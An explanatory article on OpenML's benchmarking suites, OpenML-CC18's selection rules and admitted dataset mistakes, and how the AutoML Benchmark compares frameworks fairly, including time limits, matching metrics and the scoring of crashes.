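# Joaquin Vanschoren's OpenML benchmarking suites and the AutoML Benchmark

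## Why OpenML added shared benchmark suites

OpenML is a free online platform where researchers share datasets, machine learning tasks and the results of their experiments. Joaquin Vanschoren, Jan van Rijn, Bernd Bischl and Luis Torgo founded it in 2013, according to TU Dortmund. Most of its datasets are tables in which each row is an example, such as a bank customer, and each column is a feature, such as the customer's income. A researcher fits a model to some of the rows (the training data) and checks how well it predicts one chosen column, the target, on the remaining rows (the test data). Predicting a category is called classification, and predicting a number is called regression. Two benchmarks built on the platform are meant to make such checks comparable across studies: OpenML-CC18, a set of 72 classification tasks, and the AutoML Benchmark (AMLB), which compares software that chooses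 and tunes models without an expert.

Results from different research groups are hard to compare because the groups mostly pick their own datasets and often don't report why they picked them, which version they downloaded or how they prepared it. In *OpenML Benchmarking Suites*, a 2017 preprint that they had rewritten by 2021, Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues complain that years of testing on public data have produced no standard for comparing individual studies. They say researchers take shortcuts by running small experiments, whose results should be treated with caution, are hard to reproduce and sometimes contradict each other. They also object that beating the best published score on a few datasets counts for more than a large, careful study that includes the failures of popular algorithms. They support these criticisms with papers published between 1992 and 2018 rather than a count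 of their own. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) provides a more recent count for one part of the field, covering 28 studies of methods for choosing which columns to keep, which used between 2 and 19 datasets each.

Two such studies can disagree even when both are done honestly. Suppose two groups compare the same methods, A and B, by accuracy, the percentage of test rows that a method classifies correctly. The first group works with companies and the second with biologists and engineers, so each tests on the data it has. All the numbers here are invented.

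| Dataset | Classes | Group | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 2 | First | 84 | 80 |
| Customer departures | 2 | First | 88 | 85 |
| Spam email | 2 | First | 92 | 90 |
| Plant species | Many | Second | 79 | 86 |
| Soil type | Many | Second | 81 | 85 |
| Machine fault | Many | Second | 89 | 93 |

The first group reports that A wins by 88 to 85 on average, and the second that B wins by 88 to 83. Both calculations are right. Over all six datasets, B leads by one point on average, but the more useful result is that A is better on every dataset with two classes and B on every dataset with more. Neither group could have seen this pattern from its own three datasets.

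Choosing which datasets to report can make a weak method look strong. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compares gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, with the simpler logistic regression on 66 two-class datasets. Gradient boosting did better on average, but a researcher who reported only selected datasets could make logistic regression look better. Checking against a second set of results exposed the selection with high probability, but readers of an ordinary paper rarely have a second set. In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) took a method they knew to be worthless and reported only the twenty datasets on which it beat a standard baseline, which made it look excellent. They don't accuse everyone who reports an unexplained subset of doing this, but they worry that an outsider cannot tell whether researchers chose the subset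 before or after seeing the scores.

Even two groups that name the same dataset may have used different values or predicted different columns. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a case of each. Several versions of Iris, a table of flower measurements, circulated for years with different values for some flowers, so the scores in many papers may not be comparable. The creators of the BUPA Liver Disorders dataset added its last column only to separate training rows from test rows, but in many highly cited papers, researchers mistook it for the diagnosis and trained models to predict it.

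### Data, tasks, flows and runs

OpenML already had most of the parts of a remedy before it added suites. It stores an experiment as four linked objects, each with a machine-readable description. A dataset is the data table itself. A task specifies one dataset, the column to predict, the type of problem, the evaluation procedure, the exact train-test splits and the performance measure. A flow describes the machine learning pipeline, which is the algorithm plus any preparation steps and settings. A run is the result of applying one flow to one task.

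A common way to evaluate a method is ten-fold cross-validation. Software divides the rows of a dataset into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. Two researchers who divide the rows differently will usually get slightly different scores from the same method, so each OpenML task includes the exact splits.

Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenML*, a review of the platform's first ten years, that the researcher's software downloads the task, trains the model on the researcher's own computer and sends the predictions back. OpenML's server then calculates accuracy and other measures from those predictions, so every run on a task goes through the same scoring code. However, the server cannot verify what happened before the upload. They warn of runs in which information from the test rows leaked into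 training, and of researchers who tried several random starting points and kept the one that scored best.

### What a suite is

By the time of the suites paper, OpenML held thousands of datasets. Anyone could upload one, and it was hard to know which had been checked. Bischl and colleagues proposed benchmarking suites to solve this problem. They define a suite as a set of OpenML tasks carefully chosen for testing algorithms "under a precise set of conditions".

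Because that definition lists tasks rather than datasets, it fixes the target column, the splits and the copy of the data used for each result. With only a list of datasets, researchers could still have predicted the wrong column, as in the BUPA papers, and each group could still have made its own splits. However, an error in a shared task affects everyone who uses it. Bischl and colleagues concede in their 2025 review that some tasks on the platform may specify the wrong target. Because the tasks are public, users can find and report such errors, whereas a private error may remain in a paper for decades.

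A suite also lets readers see when an author has left tasks out. An author who tests on only 60 of a suite's 72 published tasks has to explain the 12 omissions. The 2025 review lists less cherry-picking among the benefits of suites, but doesn't measure the reduction.

### Creating, retrieving and running one

To create a suite, a user first searches OpenML for tasks that meet certain conditions. The example in OpenML's *Benchmarking* guide searches for tasks with 100 to 10,000 rows and 4 to 20 features. The creator reviews the types of task found and any results already stored for them, then tightens the conditions and searches again. Scripts from the OpenML team help remove datasets that are too easy, since a dataset on which nearly every algorithm does well can't be used to tell good algorithms from bad ones. If a dataset is new to OpenML, the creator must upload it and create a task for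 it before adding it to the suite. When the creator publishes the list, OpenML assigns it an ID and a web page, where the creator can explain the purpose, the selection criteria and any ethical concerns.

Other researchers can retrieve the suite from Python, Java or R using that ID, or a short name if it has one. The tasks come in a uniform format with machine-readable descriptions. For instance, a description indicates whether a table has missing values, so the researcher's code can fill them in before training.

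To run the benchmark, a program loops over the tasks in the suite. For each task, it downloads the data, trains and tests the method on the prescribed splits, and records the score. The Python example in the suites paper does this for a one-level decision tree in about thirty lines, including the upload. Uploading is optional and needs a free account. A researcher can group the uploaded runs into a "study". Other researchers can then download those runs and compare new methods against them without repeating the experiments.

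Researchers use OpenML's shared datasets and suites far more than they upload results, so its central store of comparable results depends heavily on the people who built it. For the 2025 review, the OpenML team read 1,528 papers that cite the platform. Of these, 1,127 used its datasets and 194 used its suites, but only 27 involved uploading experimental results, and core members of OpenML co-authored about three quarters of those 27. The team blames weak incentives and the extra work of registering a task and a flow before sharing anything. Van Rijn, one of the founders, told Universiteit Leiden (2025) that there is still "no standard way to share data, models and results".

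### Why the ID and the creator matter

Before OpenML stored suites as separate objects, users grouped tasks with tags, and any user could add a tag to more tasks. Two groups using the same tag a few months apart might therefore have tested on different lists of tasks. Bischl and colleagues explain that only a suite's creator can edit or remove it, and that everyone can see who the creator is. Authors can cite a suite by its ID, and readers who doubt a choice know whom to ask.

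Suites are less permanent than the word suggests, because their creators can still change them, though no one else can. According to OpenML's guide, a creator can add and remove tasks until the suite is activated. Bischl and colleagues don't want suites to stay fixed either. They expect that researchers who keep testing on one suite will end up with methods that overfit, working well on its tasks and little else, although they had not yet seen this overfitting demonstrated. They therefore plan to release updated versions.

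A shared suite stops authors from choosing tasks that favor their own method, but the method that wins on it might not win on another reasonable set of tasks. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) cites earlier work in which even modest changes to the set of tasks produced different winners, and it describes curated suites as typically static.

### Vanschoren's wider argument

Vanschoren is an associate professor at Eindhoven University of Technology, where he leads the automated machine learning group and the OpenML team. He started OpenML out of frustration while he was a researcher in Leuven. He told Pil in *Machine learning isn't hard with OpenML* that most datasets had been inaccessible or needed weeks of work, and that published results were often very hard to reproduce: "When you try for yourself, it often doesn't work."

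Vanschoren made the broader case in a talk, *Benchmarking (in) AI research*, at the second workshop on Metascience for Machine Learning on 9 October 2025. In his slides, he called for the field to treat the creation of datasets and benchmarks as a science, with high standards and rewards for good work. The reward that matters to academics is a paper at a leading conference. But according to one slide, of 1,903 papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, only 4 introduced datasets and 10 introduced benchmarks.

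The slide's total is the one announced for NeurIPS 2020, although the slide dates it to 2021. Mila (2020), an AI institute in Quebec, reported 1,903 acceptances for 2020, whereas Synced (2021) reported 2,344 for 2021. The smaller numbers also fit 2020. Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* in April 2021, before that year's conference, that recent conferences had accepted fewer than five dataset papers a year and about ten that systematically benchmarked algorithms. The count therefore describes the last NeurIPS before the new track opened.

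Vanschoren and Yeung argued that the conference's own rules were part of the cause. Reviewers normally judge papers without knowing who wrote them, which is often impossible when the dataset is on a named group's website. The standard guidelines also did not cover matters such as how the data were collected or who would maintain them. The new track let authors reveal their names and required them to document these matters. It drew 484 submissions in its first year, of which the organisers accepted 174, and NeurIPS counted 1,995 submissions in 2025. Vanschoren acknowledged in his talk that quite a few of the track's datasets and benchmarks were no longer accessible. Since 2025, authors have had to host their data and describe them in a standard machine-readable format.

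The talk also gave a counter-example to the worry about flawed data. Researchers built ImageNot, which has as many images and classes as ImageNet but entirely different pictures and noisier labels. Models scored lower on it, but their ranking stayed the same. Vanschoren concluded that noise seems to matter less than bias. This result is more reassuring for image recognition, where ImageNot copied ImageNet's size and structure, than for tabular data, where one dataset may have a few hundred rows and the next a hundred thousand. The 66-dataset comparison shows how much the choice of tabular datasets can change the result.

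In his slides, Vanschoren recommends less chasing of top scores and asks for tests that measure "pros/cons, not 1 best overall model". He also recommends ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what each contributes, and measures beyond accuracy, such as energy use. NeurIPS moved in the same direction when it renamed the track Evaluations & Datasets for 2026, with Vanschoren as one of its five chairs. Submissions need not beat a baseline, and negative results are welcome. For the invented table, following his advice would mean publishing the difference between two-class and many-class problems and giving less emphasis to the one-point overall lead.

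## OpenML-CC18: how 72 classification tasks were chosen

OpenML-CC18 replaced the OpenML100, a suite that Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2017) introduced in *OpenML Benchmarking Suites and the OpenML100*, the first version of their preprint. The OpenML100 had 100 classification datasets, each with 500 to 100,000 rows and at most 5,000 features. In each dataset, the smallest class had to be more than 5% of the size of the largest. The team also excluded sparse data, grouped data, subsets of larger datasets, datasets without a known source, and two-class tasks derived from multiclass or regression problems.

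These rules let in some poor tests. Three of the datasets were the MONK's problems, which are small, computer-generated logic puzzles. Another, one-hundred-plants-margin, had only about 16 rows for each of its 100 plant species. The worst case may have been steel-plates-fault. The original data has a column for each of seven types of fault, and every plate has exactly one fault. The OpenML100 version used one of these columns as the target and left the other six among the features, so a model could get every answer right by checking whether all six were zero. CC18 has a corrected version with a single target of seven classes.

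### The rules and their reasons

For OpenML-CC18, Bischl and colleagues considered every verified, openly licensed dataset on OpenML by mid-2018. They added a minimum class size and excluded artificial data, time-dependent data, and datasets that very simple models solve perfectly.

They also began counting features after one-hot encoding, the usual way of turning categories into numbers. It replaces a column of categories with one column per category. Each new column contains 1 if the row belongs to that category and 0 if it doesn't, so a "safety" column with the values low, medium and high becomes three columns. A table with a single column of 6,000 different postcodes is therefore too wide for CC18.

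| Rule | Reason | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 100,000 rows | Models can train on almost any computer | Software |
| Fewer than 5,000 features after one-hot encoding | Wider tables can exhaust a computer's memory | Software |
| At least two classes, each with 20 or more rows | Ten-fold cross-validation needs enough rows of each class in every part | Software |
| Smallest class more than 0.05 times the largest | Very uneven classes need special algorithms and scores | Software |
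| No sparse data (tables of mostly zeros in a compact format) | Some models cannot handle the format | Software |
| Not solvable by one feature or a one-level decision tree | Such data cannot separate good methods from bad ones | Software |
| No perfect score for a decision tree in ten-fold cross-validation | The dataset is probably too easy | Software |
| No time dependence | Standard software often doesn't support it | A person |
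| No groups of rows about the same subject | These need special splits | A person |
| No artificial data | Its difficulty is hard to judge | A person |
| No subsets of larger datasets | There is no objective way to choose the subset | A person |
| No altered targets | There is no objective way to merge classes or cut up a number | A person |
| A known source | Users can learn what the data mean | A person |

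The team doesn't explain the rule on altered targets, so the reason given for it extends their objection to subsets.

Software can check the first seven rules by reading a dataset's description or running a simple model. Someone has to read the documentation to check the other six, because the data alone rarely show, for example, whether two rows describe the same patient. Bischl and colleagues spent several months inspecting and correcting datasets by hand, and still had to make some decisions by judgement. They wanted to exclude artificial data but keep realistic simulations, conceded that no perfect line separates the two, and removed a dataset whenever they were in doubt.

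### Two datasets against the rules

Car, a dataset of cars rated from unacceptable to very good, only just meets the numerical rules. It has 1,728 rows, and its six features become 21 columns after one-hot encoding. The smallest class has 65 rows and the largest has 1,210, a ratio of about 0.054, and five fewer rows in the smallest class would have excluded the dataset.

Yeast, a dataset for predicting where in a cell a protein is located, fails the selection criteria. Its 1,484 rows fall into ten classes, the largest with 463 rows and the smallest with 5. That ratio of about 0.01 is too low, and the smallest class also breaks the 20-row rule. Splitting five rows across ten test parts leaves at least five parts with none, and those parts can't be used to measure how well a method recognises that class.

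The car dataset's numbers alone are not enough to decide whether it belongs in the suite. It has exactly one row for each possible combination of its feature values (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728), and its ratings come from an expert-written decision model rather than from buyers, so a strict reader could call it artificial. The team kept it, although they later conceded that balance-scale, which also lists every combination of its feature values, should not have been included.

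### Four admitted mistakes

By 2021, Bischl and colleagues had acknowledged that they included four datasets by mistake, one of which was balance-scale. All four break rules that only a person could check. Sick is a newer version of another dataset, hypothyroid, with several classes merged. Electricity has time-related features. The fourth, mnist_784, contains 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and images by the same writer should stay together when software splits the data.

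The list is probably incomplete. Madelon is an artificial dataset from a 2003 competition, and the 1,080 rows of MiceProtein are 15 measurements from each of 72 mice, yet both are in the suite.

Mistakes like the one in mnist_784 can distort a model's score. Suppose one writer contributed 100 digits. Ten-fold cross-validation puts about ten of them in each part, so a model tested on ten of this writer's digits has already trained on about ninety others. If the writer's sevens look like other people's ones, the model could have learned this in training. It couldn't have done so for a new writer, so the score overstates how well it reads unfamiliar handwriting. Bischl and colleagues don't report by how much.

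The error could also change which method wins. Imagine that method A, which copies the label of the most similar training image, scores 97% with mixed writers but 92% on new writers, while method B scores 96% and 94%. A researcher who used the faulty split would choose A, although B is better for anyone whose handwriting is not in the training data. (These numbers are invented.)

### How difficult the datasets are

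The rules remove datasets that are trivially easy, but they don't measure how hard the remaining ones are. Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2021) tried to do so with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of pupils together. They treated each test row as a question and each classifier as a pupil. The theory models the probability P that a pupil of ability θ answers a question correctly:

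P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong pupils from weak ones, b is its difficulty, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. If a question has a difficulty of 1, no chance of guessing and an a of 2, a pupil of ability 0 has a 12% chance of answering correctly and a pupil of ability 2 has an 88% chance. If a is 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so a correct answer is much weaker evidence of ability. If a is negative, weaker pupils do better than stronger ones, which usually means something is wrong with the question.

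Cardoso and colleagues tested 60 of the 72 datasets. They left out 11 with more than 30,000 rows to save computing time, and one, pc4, because their software could not estimate the values for it. They used 120 neural networks of different depths, 12 ordinary models such as decision trees, and 7 artificial classifiers, including one that is always right and one that is always wrong. Difficult rows (those with a difficulty above 1) made up more than half of the test data in only 7 of the 60 datasets. In 49, fewer than 27% of rows were difficult. The team concluded that the suite is less challenging than expected but has many datasets that separate good classifiers from bad ones.

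They also proposed a half-size version, made up of the most difficult and the most discriminating datasets, as a more efficient benchmark. A neural network had the highest rating among the real classifiers on the full set of 60 datasets, and a random forest had the highest on the smaller set of 30, although their uncertainty ranges overlapped in both cases.

Cardoso, Santos and colleagues followed up in *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) by calculating the average difficulty and discrimination of each of the same 60 datasets. Five of the ten hardest datasets had negative average discrimination, and none of the other 50 did. On ilpd, a dataset of liver patients, the method scored the always-wrong classifier higher than the always-right one. The team suspects noise, outliers or uneven classes. A dataset can be hard because its data are poor, and adding more datasets like that would not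 improve a benchmark.

These estimates can't replace manual checks. Balance-scale had the highest average discrimination of all 60 datasets, so anyone who selected on that measure would keep a dataset that the suite's creators regard as a mistake. The estimates also seem to depend heavily on how one summarises them. The 2021 paper lists optdigits, a set of handwritten digits, among the three datasets with the most difficult rows, whereas the 2025 paper places it in the easier half. Most of the classifiers were similar neural networks, and the difficult rows might differ with another set of models.

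### How the choice of datasets changes results

Kohli, Feurer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Quantifying the Effect of Datasets for Benchmarking*, examined how the choice of datasets affects a method's rank. They assembled 187 classification datasets from a survey of 30 papers on deep learning for tabular data, from CC18 and from the AMLB suite. They ran 11 methods on these datasets, trying 100 combinations of settings for each. Rankings based on small random selections of datasets varied enough to support contradictory conclusions. They then sorted the datasets by age and ranked the methods on ten at a time. Four tree-based methods each ranked first at some point among datasets from 1998 to 2012, while FT-Transformer, a neural network, ranked first on datasets from around 2014.

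Of the 27 publications whose datasets were counted, 19 used ten or fewer classification datasets in their main experiments. A suite of 72 tasks protects much better against chance results, but only if the tasks are suitable, and Kohli and colleagues raise two objections that apply to CC18. They argue researchers should stop treating images as tables, because neural networks that work on the raw images do far better. All six image datasets they list, including mnist_784 and CIFAR-10, are in CC18. They also say researchers should no longer use Adult, German Credit and Diabetes, which they describe as retired or retracted. All three are also in CC18, and none of its rules would have excluded them.

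Even well-chosen tasks can give misleading results if researchers tune their models badly. In *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined TabZilla, a 2023 benchmark of 36 datasets that reuses OpenML tasks and train-test splits from CC18. Its creators had chosen each model's settings under tight time limits, comparing them on a single validation set of rows held back from training. Tschalzev and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings and compared them by five-fold cross-validation within the training data. With this tuning, a simple neural network had an average rank of 2.1, compared with 10.8 for the original version, and beat every model in the published results.

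The better tuning also removed a correlation that TabZilla had found. On these 36 datasets, the correlation between the number of rows per feature and the performance gap between neural networks and tree-based models fell from 0.73 in the original results to −0.02 in the new ones. Several later papers had compared their methods only with TabZilla's published scores, so they could have reported progress without improving on existing methods. An OpenML task doesn't specify how to choose a model's settings. Tschalzev and colleagues want OpenML to add a default procedure for this, a strong baseline score, and instructions for preparing the data.

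A 2022 benchmark by Grinsztajn and colleagues used OpenML datasets selected mainly by their statistics. Several of these datasets contained target leaks, which are features that reveal the answer and would not be available in practice, like the six fault columns in the old steel-plates-fault dataset. Other researchers had reported some of the leaks, and Tschalzev and colleagues found three more. When they removed the leaking features, every model's score fell, and the models' ranking often changed.

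### Does flawed data change the ranking?

The ImageNot experiment, which Vanschoren cites as evidence that noise matters less than bias, is more encouraging because the ranking of image models stayed the same. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) collected 1,000 web images for each of 1,000 classes that don't appear in ImageNet, choosing the images by their captions and leaving the labels unchecked. They then trained nine well-known image models from scratch. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but each model's relative improvement over AlexNet, the oldest, was nearly the same on both datasets (correlation 0.99).

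This result may not extend to leaks between training and test data. Wrong labels scattered across a test set tend to lower every model's score, so the ranking can stay the same. A leak raises scores, especially for the models that are best at exploiting it, such as method A in the handwriting example. Salaudeen and Hardt tested each model on held-out images and did not study the effect of information about those images getting into training. They also warn against assuming that their finding about noise holds for every use of a benchmark. Tschalzev and colleagues provide more direct evidence for tabular data. Rankings changed after they removed target leaks, which suggests that errors of this kind are worth fixing. That is compatible with Vanschoren's view, since a leak is closer to a bias than to noise.

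### Use, updates and a regression suite

By 2021, OpenML had 3.8 million runs on CC18's tasks, covering thousands of machine learning pipelines. Bischl and colleagues list studies that used the suite to test methods for filling in missing values and estimating a classifier's uncertainty. Some researchers dropped the larger datasets because they took too long to run, even though the suite's size limit was meant to prevent this. Vanschoren's slides from October 2025 still give 3.8 million runs. He may have reused the old number, but Tschalzev and colleagues also report that the latest leaderboard entries for most OpenML datasets are several years old.

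The team promised regular updates, but these do not seem to have appeared by late 2026. In 2021 the team planned to correct the four mistakes in new versions and to screen more than 900 datasets users had uploaded since CC18 was created. *Call for Datasets*, a notice on the research site AutoML.org, later invited submissions for a 2023 suite covering classification and regression. But in October 2025 Vanschoren was still presenting the 2018 suite of 72 datasets.

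Fischer (2023) published a regression suite, *OpenML-CTR23*, on OpenML in May 2023. The accompanying paper (Fischer, Harutyunyan, Feurer and Bischl, 2023) describes its 35 problems, in which the target is a number. Most of the rules follow CC18, including the limits on rows and features. In place of the decision-tree tests, the suite excludes any dataset that a linear model fits perfectly. It allows simulated data but excludes datasets with ethical concerns. CC18 had accepted some of these on the grounds that researchers would use them only to compare algorithms.

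CTR23 also adjusts the evaluation to dataset size. Below 1,000 rows, where a single lucky split can matter a lot, its tasks repeat ten-fold cross-validation ten times. Between 1,000 and 10,000 rows they use ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, and above 10,000 they use one split, with a third of the rows for testing.

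## How the AutoML Benchmark tries to compare systems fairly

Suites such as CC18 and CTR23 fix the data, the target and the splits, but they don't control how researchers install and run the competing software. This matters a lot for AutoML frameworks, the model-building software that the AutoML Benchmark (AMLB) compares. Most of them keep searching for better models until their time runs out, so a framework's score depends on how long it ran, which machine it ran on, and which measure it optimized. It may also crash and return nothing.

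Pieter Gijsbers of Eindhoven University of Technology, Erin LeDell and Janek Thomas began work on AMLB in the summer of 2018. In *The AutoML Benchmark*, Gijsbers (2024) recalls that researchers often made simple "user errors" with other people's frameworks, such as testing an out-of-date release. In several cases, the team found the mistake by reading the paper or looking at the code for a few minutes.

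### Three flawed comparisons

*AMLB* (Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues, 2022), the benchmark's main paper, examines earlier comparisons to show what can go wrong. Vanschoren is one of its eight authors. The final version appeared in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2024.

Balaji and Allen published one of the first such comparisons, *Benchmarking Automatic Machine Learning Frameworks* (2018), which tested four frameworks on 57 classification and 30 regression datasets from OpenML. They scored classification by weighted F1, which measures how well the predicted labels match the true ones. Three of the frameworks could search for models with a high F1. H2O AutoML couldn't, so they set it to minimise log loss, a penalty that grows as a model gives the right class a lower probability. In a two-class problem, a model that gives the right class a 51% chance predicts the same label as one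 that gives it 99%, but its log loss is much higher. H2O could therefore spend time on improvements that didn't raise its F1.

H2O came third in classification and second in regression, where it did optimise the measure used for scoring. This fits the idea that the mismatch hurt H2O in classification, but doesn't prove it. Balaji and Allen also switched off the tuning in another framework, auto_ml, because it had no time limit. To get H2O's runs to finish, they cut its search time from 3.5 hours to as little as 1.5, while auto-sklearn and TPOT had 3 hours. LeDell and Sébastien Poirier, two of the AMLB authors who criticise this comparison, develop H2O AutoML and so had a stake in it, but Balaji and Allen report all of these settings themselves.

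Ferreira and colleagues (2021) used AutoML frameworks to predict protein abundance. According to Gijsbers and colleagues, the study gave H2O six hours and GAMA, another framework, one hour. It limited TPOT, which evolves its models, to 1,000 generations of 250 candidates instead of a fixed time. Comparing the frameworks wasn't the study's main purpose, and it didn't explain the different limits. If H2O won under these conditions, readers couldn't tell whether it had a better search method or just more time.

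In *Towards Automated Machine Learning*, Truong, Walters and colleagues (2019) tested frameworks on nearly 300 datasets. They gave every framework the same 15-minute limit, chosen so that most would return a result on at least 70% of the datasets. Many runs didn't finish. On two-class problems, Ludwig failed to finish 4% of its runs, Darwin 26% and auto-sklearn 30%. Truong and colleagues concluded that H2O and Darwin slightly outperformed the rest, but warned about Darwin's missing results. Gijsbers and colleagues argue that the missing datasets are probably the hard ones, so a framework could look better because it failed on them. They therefore consider the comparison impossible to interpret, but praise Truong and colleagues for reporting results separately for different kinds of data.

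### The rules

AMLB has a rule against each of these errors except missing results, which it handles separately.

| Rule | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Public suites of 71 classification and 33 regression tasks | Authors choose datasets that suit their own framework |
| Fixed train-test splits | Frameworks train and test on different rows |
| Integration scripts written with the frameworks' developers | Researchers install or configure a rival's software wrongly |
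| Default settings | Researchers tune one framework by hand and not the others |
| Same measure for searching and scoring | A framework optimises the wrong thing, like H2O in 2018 |
| Identical machines with 8 cores and 32 GB of memory | One framework gets more computing power |
| One hour or four hours for every framework | One framework gets more time, like H2O in 2021 |

For two-class problems, AMLB uses AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random row from one class above a random row from the other. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For problems with more classes, it uses log loss, and for regression, it uses root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of a mistake. The team chose these measures partly because most frameworks can optimise them.

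The benchmark runs each framework with its default settings, except that it sets the time, cores, memory and performance measure, and the framework's developers choose its "mode", for instance one that aims for accuracy or one that aims for a simpler model. Gijsbers and colleagues keep the other defaults because they want to test the frameworks as people usually use them. The drawback is that readers can't tell from the results why a framework won. If auto-sklearn beats TPOT, the reason could be its search method, the way it combines models, or something else.

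The machines are a standard type that anyone can rent from Amazon, so other researchers can repeat the experiments if they can pay for them. The time limit applies to each of the ten rounds of cross-validation, so testing one framework on all 104 tasks can take about 1,040 machine-hours with the one-hour limit and 4,160 with the four-hour limit. Frameworks get an extra hour for loading data and making predictions, but this isn't included in the time limit they are given. The machines have no graphics processors (GPUs), so the team left out frameworks such as Auto-Keras that benefit greatly from them. The team also describes the machines' eight cores as very modest by current standards, and frameworks that make good use of many cores might do better on larger machines.

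Each integration script installs the framework, passes it the data and collects its predictions in fewer than 250 lines of code. Working with the frameworks' developers makes mistakes less likely, but it doesn't make the benchmark team neutral. LeDell and Poirier develop H2O AutoML, and Gijsbers and Vanschoren created GAMA, and both frameworks are in the comparison. The code and results are public, so rivals can check them. Most results are for framework versions from June 2023, but the team reused some results for September 2021 versions where it judged that the software hadn't changed substantially.

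Researchers can start the whole process with one command:

`python runbenchmark.py autosklearn openml/s/271 1h8c`

The command specifies the framework (auto-sklearn), the suite (OpenML suite 271, the 71 classification tasks) and the limits (one hour and eight cores). The software then installs auto-sklearn, downloads the data, runs every task and calculates the scores. By default it runs on the user's own computer, where some frameworks ignore the limits on cores and memory. Adding `-m aws` runs it on rented Amazon machines that have only the permitted cores and memory. Gijsbers says this automation stops people from accidentally training on test data or optimising the wrong measure, but warns that new releases of the frameworks can still introduce bugs.

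### Choosing the tasks

The team selected the tasks from earlier AutoML papers, competitions and benchmarks, including CC18. AMLB allows much larger datasets than CC18. Its largest classification dataset, KDDCup99, has 4.9 million rows, and KDDCup09-Upselling has nearly 15,000 columns. AMLB also accepts very uneven classes, so its 71 tasks include Yeast, which CC18's rules exclude. Gijsbers and colleagues reason that ordinary suites leave out awkward data because many algorithms can't handle it, whereas an AutoML framework is supposed to handle it without help.

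There seems to be no minimum dataset size either. In the 2021 version of their suites paper, Bischl and colleagues say that AMLB and CC18 share a minimum, but AMLB's list includes arcene, which has 100 rows. They may have been describing AMLB's first version, whose smallest dataset had 690 rows. Arcene's size makes its scores imprecise. Each test fold has ten rows, usually with four or five in the smaller class, which gives about 25 pairs of rows from opposite classes. Misordering one more pair lowers the AUC by about 0.04.

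AMLB is stricter than CC18 about difficulty, as it can also reject a dataset that a random forest or logistic regression solves perfectly, or one on which these simple models and all the frameworks score the same. It limits image data too, although it includes Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. To avoid favouring one field, the team took only two of CC18's six datasets on software defects.

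The team broke its own rules to keep some datasets. It kept a few artificial ones because they were hard or widely used, and it kept the airlines datasets "for historical reasons." It excluded free-text columns because most frameworks couldn't process them properly. Gijsbers now considers this a glaring omission, since text is common in real tables and modern frameworks can use it.

### What to do about crashes

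When a framework crashes or runs more than an hour over its limit, AMLB gives it the score of the constant predictor for that fold. This baseline ignores the features. In classification it always predicts the class frequencies, which gives an AUC of 0.5, and in regression it always predicts the average.

Suppose that framework A averages an AUC of 0.80 over ten folds, while framework B averages 0.85 on eight folds and crashes on the other two. The winner depends on how the benchmark treats the crashes. (These numbers are invented, including the 0.75 for the random forest.)

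| Score for each crash | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; average the other folds | 0.80 | 0.85 | B |
| Random forest, 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 | B |
| Constant predictor, 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 | A |

With AMLB's rule, B's average is (8 × 0.85 + 2 × 0.50) / 10 = 0.78. B would win with any replacement score above 0.60.

Gijsbers and colleagues reject the first option because crashes don't happen at random. They are linked to properties such as dataset size and class imbalance, which may also make prediction harder. If A scored 0.60 on the two folds where B crashed, it must have averaged 0.85 on the other eight, the same as B. B would then appear to lead only because its average leaves out the two hardest folds.

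Balaji and Allen had handled failures differently, removing a run for all four frameworks if any one of them failed on it. This compares the frameworks on the same data, but a framework gets no credit for finishing runs that others fail. H2O caused 23 of the 29 removals and auto-sklearn caused none.

Gijsbers and colleagues give two reasons for not using a random forest as the replacement, though it might seem more realistic because developers could build one into their frameworks as a fallback. Training a forest on a large dataset takes a lot of time, so a framework that crashed would get credit for training it hadn't done. Many crashes also stop the whole program, so the framework couldn't have used a fallback.

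The team admits that the rule is still harsh, and hopes the penalty will encourage developers to make their frameworks more reliable. But a user whose framework runs out of memory would probably try a bigger machine or train a simple model rather than predict the average for everyone. If B can finish on a second attempt, a user may well be better off with B. AMLB's scores therefore combine model quality with software reliability, and readers who care about only one need to look at the failures separately. The team also made an exception for a bug in one version of AutoGluon, because its developers had already fixed it. Developers may since have fixed other bugs that did count against their frameworks.

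### When a framework has already seen the test data

Some frameworks use meta-learning, where results from earlier datasets help decide where to start on a new one. Auto-sklearn calculates 38 statistics for the new dataset, such as its size, finds the 25 most similar datasets in its records, and starts with the models that worked best on those. If the new dataset is itself in the records, auto-sklearn can look up a good model for it, an advantage it wouldn't have on a user's private data.

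*An Open Source AutoML Benchmark* (Gijsbers, LeDell and colleagues, 2019), the paper on AMLB's first version, left this problem unsolved. It starred auto-sklearn's scores on 8 of the 39 datasets because auto-sklearn's records included those datasets. Auto-sklearn beat H2O on 3 of those 8 and 7 of the other 31, which is too little evidence to tell whether the overlap helped.

For the later version, the team configured auto-sklearn to ignore any of those 39 datasets that were among the 208 OpenML datasets in its records. But auto-sklearn can exclude datasets only by name, so it could still use a copy stored under a different name.

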